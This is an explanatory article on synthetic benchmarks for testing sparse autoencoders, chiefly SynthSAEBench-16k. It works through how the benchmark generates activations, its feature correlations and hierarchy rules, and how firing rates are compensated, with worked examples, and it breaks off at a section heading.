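# Synthetic benchmarks with known feature hierarchies for testing sparse autoencoders

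## What sparse autoencoders are asked to find, and why synthetic data is used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that a person can understand. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. SAEs are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the parts that a real network uses. In a synthetic benchmark, experimenters replace the real network with a program that generates similar states from parts they have chosen, so they can compare the SAE's output with those parts.

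### Activations, features and directions

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long. This vector is called the layer's activation for that word. The individual numbers (the neurons) seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

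Directions in the space of activations often make more sense than single neurons. A feature, in the usage followed here, is a property that the network represents by adding a particular direction to the activation whenever the property is present. The blog post *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives an idealised case: an activation equal to 2 times a "royal" direction, plus 0.5 times a "male" direction, plus 3 times a "young" direction would stand for the word "prince". In general form,

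$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where $a$ is the activation, $b$ a constant offset, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length 1) and $c_i$ its strength on this input. A feature fires when $c_i$ is above zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts in this additive way. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that because linear operations make up most of a network's computation, a linear format is the natural one for its layers to write and read. The hypothesis covers only how features combine into an activation, so the network can still use nonlinear computation to determine from the text whether a feature is present. The hypothesis may also fail for some concepts. Chanin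 and Garriga-Alonso (2026) adopt it in *SynthSAEBench*, which introduces the main synthetic benchmark, but acknowledge rival accounts, including one in which a feature occupies a curved surface instead of a single line.

### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it requires the features' directions to overlap.

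A two-dimensional example shows the problem with representing more features than there are dimensions. Five features have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with feature 1 pointing along (1, 0). If feature 1 fires alone with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The obvious way to estimate each feature's strength is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1, but it also gives 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side of the circle, none of which fired. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference. A cut-off between 0.31 and 1 removes them in this case. But if the two neighbours fire together with strength 1 each while feature 1 stays off, their directions add up to (0.62, 0). Feature 1 firing alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same vector, so the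 two cases can't be told apart from the activation.

Such collisions do little harm when features are sparse, meaning each fires on few inputs, because a given pair of neighbours then seldom fires together. Overlaps also tend to be smaller in higher dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, far below the 0.31 in the example.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features fired often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features fired rarely, it stored more than two, although they interfered with one another.

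### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to run the sum above backwards: from activations alone, it has to work out the directions and which of them are present in each sample. It has an encoder, a layer of hidden units called latents, and a decoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

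The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, takes a dot product with one row of weights per latent, adds a bias per latent, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets low values to zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f$ holds one number per latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. If training has gone well, the decoder directions match the features' directions and each latent fires when its feature does.

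In the five-feature example, one could build the encoder by hand, setting each latent's row to 1.45 times its feature's direction and its bias to −0.45. When feature 1 fires at strength 1, its latent correctly outputs 1 and all the others output 0. At strength 2, however, the latents of the two neighbouring features output 0.45 instead of 0. A single row of weights and a fixed bias cannot filter out interference at every strength.

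Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda S + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ for using too many latents, with weight $\lambda$. The third, which some designs omit, discourages dead latents, which never fire and can waste much of an SAE. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no measures to prevent it. The true features do not appear in the loss. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations will be the one in terms of the network's own features.

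Sparsity therefore carries most of the weight. With twice as many latents as dimensions and no limit on how many may fire, an SAE could copy each number of the activation straight through, with one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, and rebuild everything while separating nothing. Designs differ mainly in how they impose the limit:

- An L1 SAE adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values.
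- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each sample and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same quota to a whole batch of samples, so that $k$ is only an average and one sample may use more latents than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

Gao and colleagues prefer TopK to an L1 penalty partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every latent towards zero. Suppose one latent with value $x$ has to reconstruct the number 2, and the penalty equals $x$. The loss $(2 - x)^2 + x$ is lowest at $x = 1.5$, which is 25% too low. TopK also lets the experimenter directly set L0, the average number of latents active per sample, whereas reaching a given L0 with an L1 penalty requires tuning $\lambda$.

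### Probes, which need labels

Researchers often want to know about one particular concept, say whether a text is in French. For that they can use a logistic probe, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of the concept from the activation:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Someone must first collect activations and label each one as French or not French. Training then picks the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that best predict the labels. The main attraction of an SAE is that it needs no labels, so in principle it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

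A k-sparse probe combines the two methods by fitting a logistic probe to at most $k$ SAE latents instead of the raw activation. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that high accuracy at small $k$ means the concept aligns with a small number of latents. Gao and colleagues used $k = 1$. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitted a probe to each latent, and recorded the best result for each task.

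### The missing answer key

A k-sparse probe tests an SAE against concepts that people have chosen, which may not be the features the network uses. Gao and colleagues concede that their version relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The term "feature" is itself hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without fully committing to any.

Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found meaningful structure either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per sample could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, yet reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a combination of manual inspection of the features, how often each one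 fired, the reconstruction error, and toy models in which they knew the ground truth.

Later work made the evidence more systematic but did not close the gap. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed comparing SAEs with feature dictionaries built under supervision for a specific task, which requires the researcher to already know the relevant concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight metrics and released more than 200 SAEs on which to compare them. One of the metrics is k-sparse probing. Another has a language model describe a latent and then checks how well the description predicts when the latent fires. These are proxy metrics. Each scores something a good SAE should do, because recovery of the true features can't be measured directly. As Chanin observes, SAE designers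 choose between designs based on small differences in such scores, and later work builds on the chosen designs, so an unreliable proxy can misdirect a whole line of research.

### Synthetic data, from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used synthetic features to study how networks store features. They said they did this because no ground truth existed. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, used synthetic data to test whether an SAE could recover the features.

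Their design is still recognisable in current benchmarks. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* describes how they drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the true features and made about 5 of them fire on each sample. Some features fired more often than others, and some pairs tended to fire together. They then trained an L1 SAE on about 15 million of the resulting vectors. To score it, they found each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction and averaged these values over all the features. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way.

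The SAE recovered the directions well without careful tuning, as L1 penalties from about 0.03 to about 0.3 worked. It needed at least as many latents as there were features, but having up to eight times as many did little damage. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy-data part of the work and reports that others had done so too.

The same method gave less clear results on a real language model with 31 million parameters. Sharkey and his co-authors had three ways to estimate the number of features when the true number was unknown. On the real model, the first suggested roughly 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, the second gave no confident figure, and the third seemed not to work. The explanatory post lists the possible reasons: the assumptions about how networks represent concepts could be wrong, the SAEs could have been too small or undertrained, or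 the toy data could have lacked something that real data has. The results did not show which explanation was right, but the possible gap in the toy data became a reason to build more realistic synthetic data.

For the next few years researchers mostly built their own toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that nearly all work on new SAE designs includes a synthetic experiment, often with fewer than 10 independent features, and otherwise with a model built for one paper to study a single complication such as correlation. Even models this small can expose faults. The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes SAEs that learned combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or sparsity coefficient. But results from different toy models are hard to compare, and a design that works with ten features may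 fail with thousands. SynthSAEBench was created to provide a common standard. Its standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and a built-in hierarchy.

### Why a hierarchy makes a hard test

Many concepts are special cases of others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. In a feature hierarchy, the more specific feature (the child) fires only when the more general one (its parent) fires. Text about a golden retriever then produces an activation containing the "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal" directions added together, while the activation for text about a sparrow contains the "animal" direction but not the "dog" direction.

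Sharkey's data had pairs of features that tended to fire together, but a hierarchy is stricter, because the child's direction never appears in the SAE's input without the parent's. Training for sparsity also favors the wrong solution. A faithful description of the golden retriever uses three latents, but a single latent pointing along the sum of the three directions can reconstruct much the same vector, and the loss favors using fewer latents. One result is absorption, in which the child's latent takes over the parent's direction and the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present.

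On a real model this error is hard to recognise. If a latent that seems to mean "animal" fails to fire on a passage about golden retrievers, the SAE may have missed the feature, or the network may never have had a general "animal" feature. With synthetic data the experimenter can look up whether the parent feature fired.

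## Generating activations from a known set of features

The SynthSAEBench generator computes the sum $a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$ from features that the experimenter has chosen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fix the directions $d_i$ and the offset $b$ when they create a model. For each sample, the generator then draws which features fire and how strongly. The strengths $c_i$ remain available alongside the activation as ground truth. The design extends the Bernoulli-Gaussian model from earlier research on dictionary learning, in which each feature fires independently with a fixed probability and a strength drawn from a normal distribution.

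### Choosing the directions

For each of $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, the program draws $D$ numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_D)$$

Every direction then has length 1, so the strength $c_i$ alone determines how much a feature adds to the activation. Some pairs of directions will overlap more than others by chance. An optional second stage, orthogonalisation, reduces these overlaps by gradient descent on

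$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 + \kappa \sum_i (\|d_i\|_2 - 1)^2$$

The first term penalises overlap between directions, and the second, with weight $\kappa$, keeps their lengths near 1. The program then rescales every direction to length exactly 1.

Orthogonalisation can reduce the first term only slightly when features far outnumber dimensions. A standard bound shows that this term cannot fall below $N^2/D - N$ for $N$ unit vectors in $D$ dimensions, and 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions already come within 5% of that minimum.

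### Measuring the overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise the amount of superposition in a model by the mean maximum absolute cosine similarity:

$$\rho_{mm} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

$\rho_{mm}$ is the average, over all features, of each feature's largest absolute dot product with another feature's direction. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1) have dot products of 0.6 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and −0.8 for the second and third. The largest overlaps are therefore 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and $\rho_{mm}$ is about 0.73. A value of 0 would mean that all the directions are perpendicular.

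SynthSAEBench-16k has a $\rho_{mm}$ of about 0.15. This is about four times the typical overlap between two of its features, because $\rho_{mm}$ is based on each feature's largest overlap with any of the other 16,383.

An independent estimate comes close to this figure. Dot products between random unit vectors behave roughly like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$, and the largest of $N$ such draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations from zero. For random directions, therefore,

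$$\rho_{mm} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

which gives 0.16 for the benchmark. The formula also implies that the overlap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$ as dimensions are added, and the values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured roughly follow that rule.

Because $N$ enters only through its logarithm, adding features raises the overlap slowly. In 768 dimensions, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to a million raises the estimate from 0.16 to 0.19. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the same pattern over a grid of model sizes. Orthogonalisation lowered $\rho_{mm}$ by 10–20% across the grid and left it below 0.08 with 262,144 features in 4,096 dimensions. They argue from this that 16,384 features, though few for a real language model, can model the overlap among many more.

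An overlap of 0.15 between two features does little harm, but overlaps add up across all the features that fire together. Taking the dot product of an activation with one feature's direction, after subtracting the offset, gives

$$d_i \cdot (a - b) = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The second term is interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that with a linear read-out, about $k^2 \log N$ dimensions suffice to keep it small for every combination of $k$ active features, and nearly as many are necessary. About $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions suffice for a nonlinear method. Their linear construction keeps every overlap below $\epsilon/k$, so the total error from $k$ features of strength at most 1 can't exceed $\epsilon$.

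SynthSAEBench-16k is far from meeting that condition, since about 34 features fire per sample and overlaps of 0.15 are common among nearest neighbours. But in most samples the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. I roughly estimate the usual interference from 33 other features as $\sqrt{33/768} \approx 0.21$ times the strength of one feature, which still matters when there are thousands of features to read. If a feature counted as present whenever its dot product exceeded half the usual strength, roughly 130 silent features would pass on each sample, along with most of the 34 that fired.

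### Deciding which features fire

Each feature has its own firing probability $p_i$. The default is a Zipfian distribution, named after the pattern in word frequencies, in which

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The program scales these values to lie between a chosen minimum and maximum. With the benchmark's exponent of 0.5, feature 100 has a tenth of the weight of feature 1 before scaling, and feature 10,000 has a hundredth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a power law because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. The skew also makes the test harder, because an SAE trains on few examples of the rare features, while the frequent ones can dominate its reconstruction loss. The toolkit offers constant, linearly falling and uniformly random probabilities as alternatives.

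If features fired independently, the program could toss a separate coin for each. To make some of them tend to fire together, it first draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and lets a feature fire when its number exceeds a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

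Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A standard normal draw has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33, so a feature that fires with probability 1% has a threshold of 2.33. This method, a Gaussian copula, lets the experimenter set the correlations without changing how often each feature fires.

A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features has 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid storing it by building the correlations from a small number $r$ of shared influences. Each feature has a row of $r$ weights $F_{ik}$, and its number is

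$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik} u_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\, v_i, \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik}^2$$

where all the $u_k$ and $v_i$ are standard normal draws. All features share the $u_k$ of a given sample, while each $v_i$ belongs to one feature. The term $\delta_i$ brings the variance of $g_i$ up to 1, so the thresholds stay correct. With $r = 25$ the program stores about 410,000 weights. It draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the correlation scale, which is 0.1 in the benchmark.

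### How strong the correlations are

A scale of 0.1 does not mean a correlation of 0.1. The calculation in this subsection is also independent of the paper and uses only its formulas. The correlation between the numbers drawn for two features is

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Each product in this sum has mean 0 and standard deviation $s^2$, and adding $r$ independent products multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{r}$. Typical correlations are therefore

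$$s^2 \sqrt{r} = 0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$$

in size, about half of them positive and half negative. Only a few dozen of the 134 million pairs should exceed 0.3. For two features that each fire on 1% of samples, a correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that the second fires, given that the first does, from 1% to about 1.4%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also train SAEs on variants of the benchmark with scales from 0 to 0.25. At 0.25 the same formula would give typical correlations of 0.31, but a safeguard in the generator prevents this. The quantity $\delta_i$ is a variance and can't be negative, so if any $\delta_i$ falls below 0.01, the program shrinks all the weights by the factor

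$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99}{\max_i \sum_k F_{ik}^2}}$$

The feature with the largest weights sets the limit for all 16,384. A sum of 25 squared standard normal draws averages 25, but the largest of 16,384 such sums is about 63. The safeguard takes effect once $63 s^2$ exceeds 0.99, at a scale of about 0.125. Raising the scale further has no effect, and typical correlations stay at $5 \times 0.99/63 \approx 0.08$. The upper half of the tested range therefore gives nearly the same correlation strength throughout, and none of it tests strong correlations between most features.

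Users who want stronger correlations can build the matrix another way. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the toolkit, includes an example with 16 features in which 70% of pairs have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 in magnitude. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the strong dependencies between features come from the hierarchy.

### Strengths and the finished activation

When a feature fires, the program draws its strength from a normal distribution and replaces any negative result with zero:

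$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i w_i), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Each feature has its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The benchmark's means lie between 4 and 5 and its standard deviations average about 0.6, so the ReLU rarely changes a value. Nearly every firing is strong, which makes features easier to tell from interference than if many firings were close to zero.

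The program then applies the hierarchy by setting to zero the strength of any child feature whose parent is inactive. It multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction and adds the offset.

We can work through one sample by hand using the three directions from the overlap example. Suppose there is a single shared influence ($r = 1$), with weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for the three features. Features 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.36, and feature 3 is independent of both. The values of $\sqrt{\delta_i}$ are 0.8, 0.8 and 1. If the shared draw is 1.5 and the separate draws are −0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the result for feature 2 is $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.62$.

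| Feature | Direction | Firing probability | Threshold | $g_i$ | Fires? | Mean strength | Strength $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 | yes | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.62 | yes | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.70 | no | 4.0 | 0 |

The strengths follow from a standard deviation of 0.5 and draws of 0.4 for feature 1 and −1.0 for feature 2. If the shared draw had been 0, neither feature 1 nor feature 2 would have reached its threshold. With an offset of (0.5, 0.5) and no hierarchy, the activation is

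$$a = 5.2\,(1, 0) + 4.0\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5) = (8.1, 3.7)$$

An SAE receives only the activation (8.1, 3.7), while the experimenter also knows the feature strengths (5.2, 4.0, 0). Subtracting the offset and taking dot products with the three feature directions gives 7.6, 7.1 and −3.2. All three differ from the true strengths because of interference between the features.

### The SynthSAEBench-16k settings

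Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distribute the benchmark as a finished model with fixed directions and probabilities, so everyone tests against the same features. They aimed for a model that was difficult but quick to run.

| Setting | Value | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | Compromise between scale and sampling speed |
| Dimensions | 768 | Same width as Pythia-160m, a small open language model |
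| Orthogonalisation | 100 steps, learning rate 0.0003 | Reduces accidental overlap between directions |
| Overlap ($\rho_{mm}$) | about 0.15 | Follows from the numbers of features and dimensions; challenging but tractable |
| Firing probabilities | Zipfian, exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 | Concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws |
| Mean strengths | from 5.0 (most frequent feature) to 4.0 (rarest) | Together with L0, set the length of the activations |
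| Standard deviations of strengths | absolute value of a normal draw with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 | Real features probably differ in how much their strength varies |
| Correlations | rank 25, scale 0.1 | Add dependencies beyond those of the hierarchy |
| L0 | about 34 | Results from the other settings |
| Activation norm | mean 28, standard deviation 5 | Roughly matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m |

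The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 active per sample, according to the benchmark's documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, so the figure of 25 matters when choosing an SAE's L0.

The paper gives the offset a norm of 10, while the configuration published in the documentation sets a bias parameter of 0.5. This difference has little effect on the norm of the activations. Thirty-four features with an average strength of about 4.8 and nearly perpendicular directions produce a norm of about $4.8 \times \sqrt{34} \approx 28$, and an offset of norm 10 would raise it only to about 30.

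Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stopped at 16,384 features mainly because larger models generate samples more slowly. On a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor, they generated about 600,000 samples per second from models with fewer than 1,000 features, 300,000 from one with 16,384, and 7,000 from one with a million. At those rates, 100 million samples take about 5 minutes with 16,384 features and 4 hours with a million.

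### An alternative design with grouped features

Other researchers have made different choices at almost every step. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) used synthetic data in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* to test a method that trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Like Sharkey and his co-authors, they used 512 features in 256 dimensions. They drew the directions from a normal distribution without rescaling them to length 1, which makes little difference because the lengths vary by only about 4%.

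Their data has only two features per dimension, while SynthSAEBench-16k has 21. But the formula $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$ gives their data a $\rho_{mm}$ of about 0.22, higher than the benchmark's 0.15, because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions.

Marks and colleagues created correlations by dividing the features into 12 groups of about 43. They write that the program picks one group at random for each sample and activates three features from it, but also that each sample has 36 active features, which would require three from every group. The two versions produce opposite correlations within a group. If only one group is active, two features from the same group fire together about eight times as often as independent features would, and features from different groups never fire together. If every group contributes exactly three, activating one feature leaves fewer places for the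 others in its group, so two features from the same group fire together about 30% less often than independent ones. The first version would test an SAE on much stronger positive correlations than SynthSAEBench does, but with only three active features there would be very little interference.

The grouping also weakens their attempt to make some features rarer than others. They assign weights that fall by 1% from each feature to the next, so the first has about 170 times the weight of the last. But the program uses these weights only to choose within a group, where the largest is about 1.5 times the smallest. If it picks groups with equal probability, all 512 features fire at similar rates. That makes them easier to learn than the features of SynthSAEBench, whose intended firing probabilities differ by up to a factor of 800.

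Marks and colleagues draw feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1, so many firings are weak. With 36 active features, interference on a simple dot product is typically about 0.21, and about one firing in five is weaker than that. An SAE can therefore miss many firings in this grouped data even if it has learned every direction correctly. In SynthSAEBench-16k, interference is about 1 but strengths are 4 to 5, so few firings are weak enough to be missed this way.

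## Building the hierarchy into the data

The SynthSAEBench generator draws a strength for every feature, edits the strengths to obey a hierarchy, and then adds up the directions. The hierarchy is a forest, meaning a set of separate trees. Each node is one feature, and every feature except the roots has exactly one parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply three rules to each sample in a fixed order: parent gating, mutual exclusion between siblings, and scaling by the parent's strength.

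### Gating, exclusion and scaling

Parent gating turns off a child feature whenever its parent is inactive. An active parent isn't enough to activate the child, so when "animal" is active, "dog" must still pass its own threshold.

Mutual exclusion allows at most one child of a given parent to stay active. If several children are active, the program keeps one at random and sets the rest to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "dog" and "bird", since one animal cannot be both. The rule suits single objects better than text, because a sentence about a dog chasing a bird involves both, and a language model may represent both in the same activation. The toolkit lets users choose what share of parents have exclusive children, and SynthSAEBench-16k sets it to 100%. Roots do not exclude one another, so several trees can be active in one sample.

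The scaling rule multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's mean:

$$c_i^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{c_P}{\mu_P}\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of child $i$ before scaling, and $c_P$ and $\mu_P$ are the actual and mean strengths of its parent $P$.

If "dog" is 20% stronger than usual, "golden retriever" also becomes 20% stronger. The scaling ratio averages about 1, so the child's mean strength hardly changes. The strengths of parent and child would otherwise be independent, but this rule gives them a correlation of about 0.7 if both vary by the same percentage before scaling. If the program applies the rule level by level, the variation accumulates, and a level 3 feature varies about twice as much in percentage terms as a root.

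The table follows one sample through the three rules. The mean strengths are 5.0 for "animal" and 4.5 for "dog".

| Feature | Parent | Strength drawn | After gating | After exclusion | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | none | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| dog | animal | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| golden retriever | dog | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| bird | animal | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow | bird | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
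| vehicle | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | vehicle | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Truck" is removed because its parent, "vehicle", did not fire. "Dog" and "bird" both pass the gating step, and the random choice between them selects "dog". "Sparrow" is removed along with "bird", since it would otherwise be active without its parent. The final activation is the offset plus 6.0 times the "animal" direction, 5.4 times the "dog" direction and 4.8 times the "golden retriever" direction.

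### The benchmark's 128 trees

SynthSAEBench-16k has 128 root features, with four children per node and three levels below each root. Each tree therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, and the 128 trees have 10,880 in total. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree, so gating and exclusion don't apply to them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign features to nodes in breadth-first order, starting with the most frequent. The 128 features with the highest intended firing probabilities become roots, the next 512 go to level 1, and so on. General features are thus more common than specific ones, and no child has a higher intended probability than its parent. The 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees, and include every feature from the roots to level 2 plus 1,408 from level 3. An SAE with the recommended width of 4,096 latents would therefore have to handle the hierarchy even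 if it learned only the most frequent features.

Decode Research's documentation describes how users can build other forests by setting the number of roots, the number of children per node and the maximum depth, and how they can write out a small tree by hand. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also test a variant with two children per node and six levels below the root, which places 16,256 features in trees and leaves 128 outside.

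### Compensating for lost firings

Gating and exclusion make children fire less often than the experimenter specified. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of samples and has four exclusive children, each of which should fire on 2% of all samples. If the program sampled each child with a probability of 2%, gating alone would cut its rate to 20% × 2% = 0.4%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for gating by dividing the child's sampling probability by the parent's firing probability. In the example, this multiplies 0.02 by 5 and gives 0.10. That would be exactly right if siblings could fire together, since 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. But exclusion removes some of those firings. When the parent is active, the chance that at least one of the four children passes its threshold is $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$. Exactly one then survives, and each child is equally likely to be the survivor, so each child's overall rate is

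$$0.2 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^4}{4} \approx 0.0172$$

This is 14% below the target. To make up the difference, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply an exclusion factor to child $i$ of parent $P$:

$$\gamma_i^{\text{ME}} = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}$$

The sum is the expected number of siblings that compete with the child when the parent is active. Here it is 3 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.3, so the factor is 1.3. The program then samples each child with probability 0.02 × 5 × 1.3 = 0.13, which lowers the child's threshold from 2.05 to 1.13. The resulting rate is

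$$0.2 \times \frac{1 - 0.87^4}{4} \approx 0.0214$$

or 7% too high.

The correction overshoots because it counts each competitor as a certain loss, but a child with one competitor is still kept half the time. Counting half a loss per competitor would reduce the factor to 1.15. This is slightly too low, giving a rate of 0.0193, because raising the sampling probabilities also creates more competitors. The exact factor for this example is about 1.2, found by solving $(1 - (1-q)^4)/4 = 0.1$ for the sampling probability $q$.

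Each child's correction assumes that its parent fires at the intended rate, so small errors can grow with depth. If every level overshot by 7%, level 3 features would fire about 22% too often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the method does not account for these interactions between levels, and that correlations between siblings can also push rates off target. They report that the correction still brings actual rates much closer to the specified ones.

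### Where compensation runs out

SynthSAEBench-16k has a larger error in the opposite direction. At most one of a parent's exclusive children can fire at a time, and only when the parent does, so the children's firing rates cannot add up to more than the parent's. Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible with exclusive children, and the benchmark's settings create this problem for most of its families.

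The 50th root, for example, has an intended rate of about 5.4%. Its four children have intended rates of about 2.0% each, or 7.9% together, but they can average no more than 1.4% each, however often the program samples them. The same problem affects every root except the 12 most frequent, and nearly all the parents below them.

The estimates in the next table, like the figures for the 50th root, come from an independent calculation using the published formulas. They assume that the program rescales the power law linearly to fit between the minimum and maximum probabilities, and they ignore the weak random correlations.

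| Position | Features | Intended number active per sample | Estimated number active per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Level 1 | 512 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Level 2 | 2,048 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Level 3 | 8,192 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 16,384 | 59 | 34 |

The estimated total matches the L0 of about 34 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. The same calculation gives 25 for the 4,096 most frequent features, which also agrees with their figure. Without any compensation, L0 would be only about 13, because few child features would stay active after gating.

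A typical activation therefore consists of about eight paths, most running from a root down to level 3, plus four or five features from outside the trees. On average, level 3 features fire at about a third of their intended rate. Measuring a particular feature's firing rate from samples is more reliable than using its configured probability.

The ceiling also means that an active parent nearly always has an active child, because the program samples the children so often. Roots fire without a child only about 11% of the time, and the dozen most frequent roots account for most of those cases. At level 1, parents fire without a child in roughly one in a thousand firings or fewer. For most parents, the data therefore gives an SAE very few samples of the parent without a child. This probably encourages absorption, which *A is for Absorption* attributes to the pressure for sparsity whenever features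 form a hierarchy.

### Firing hierarchy and geometric hierarchy

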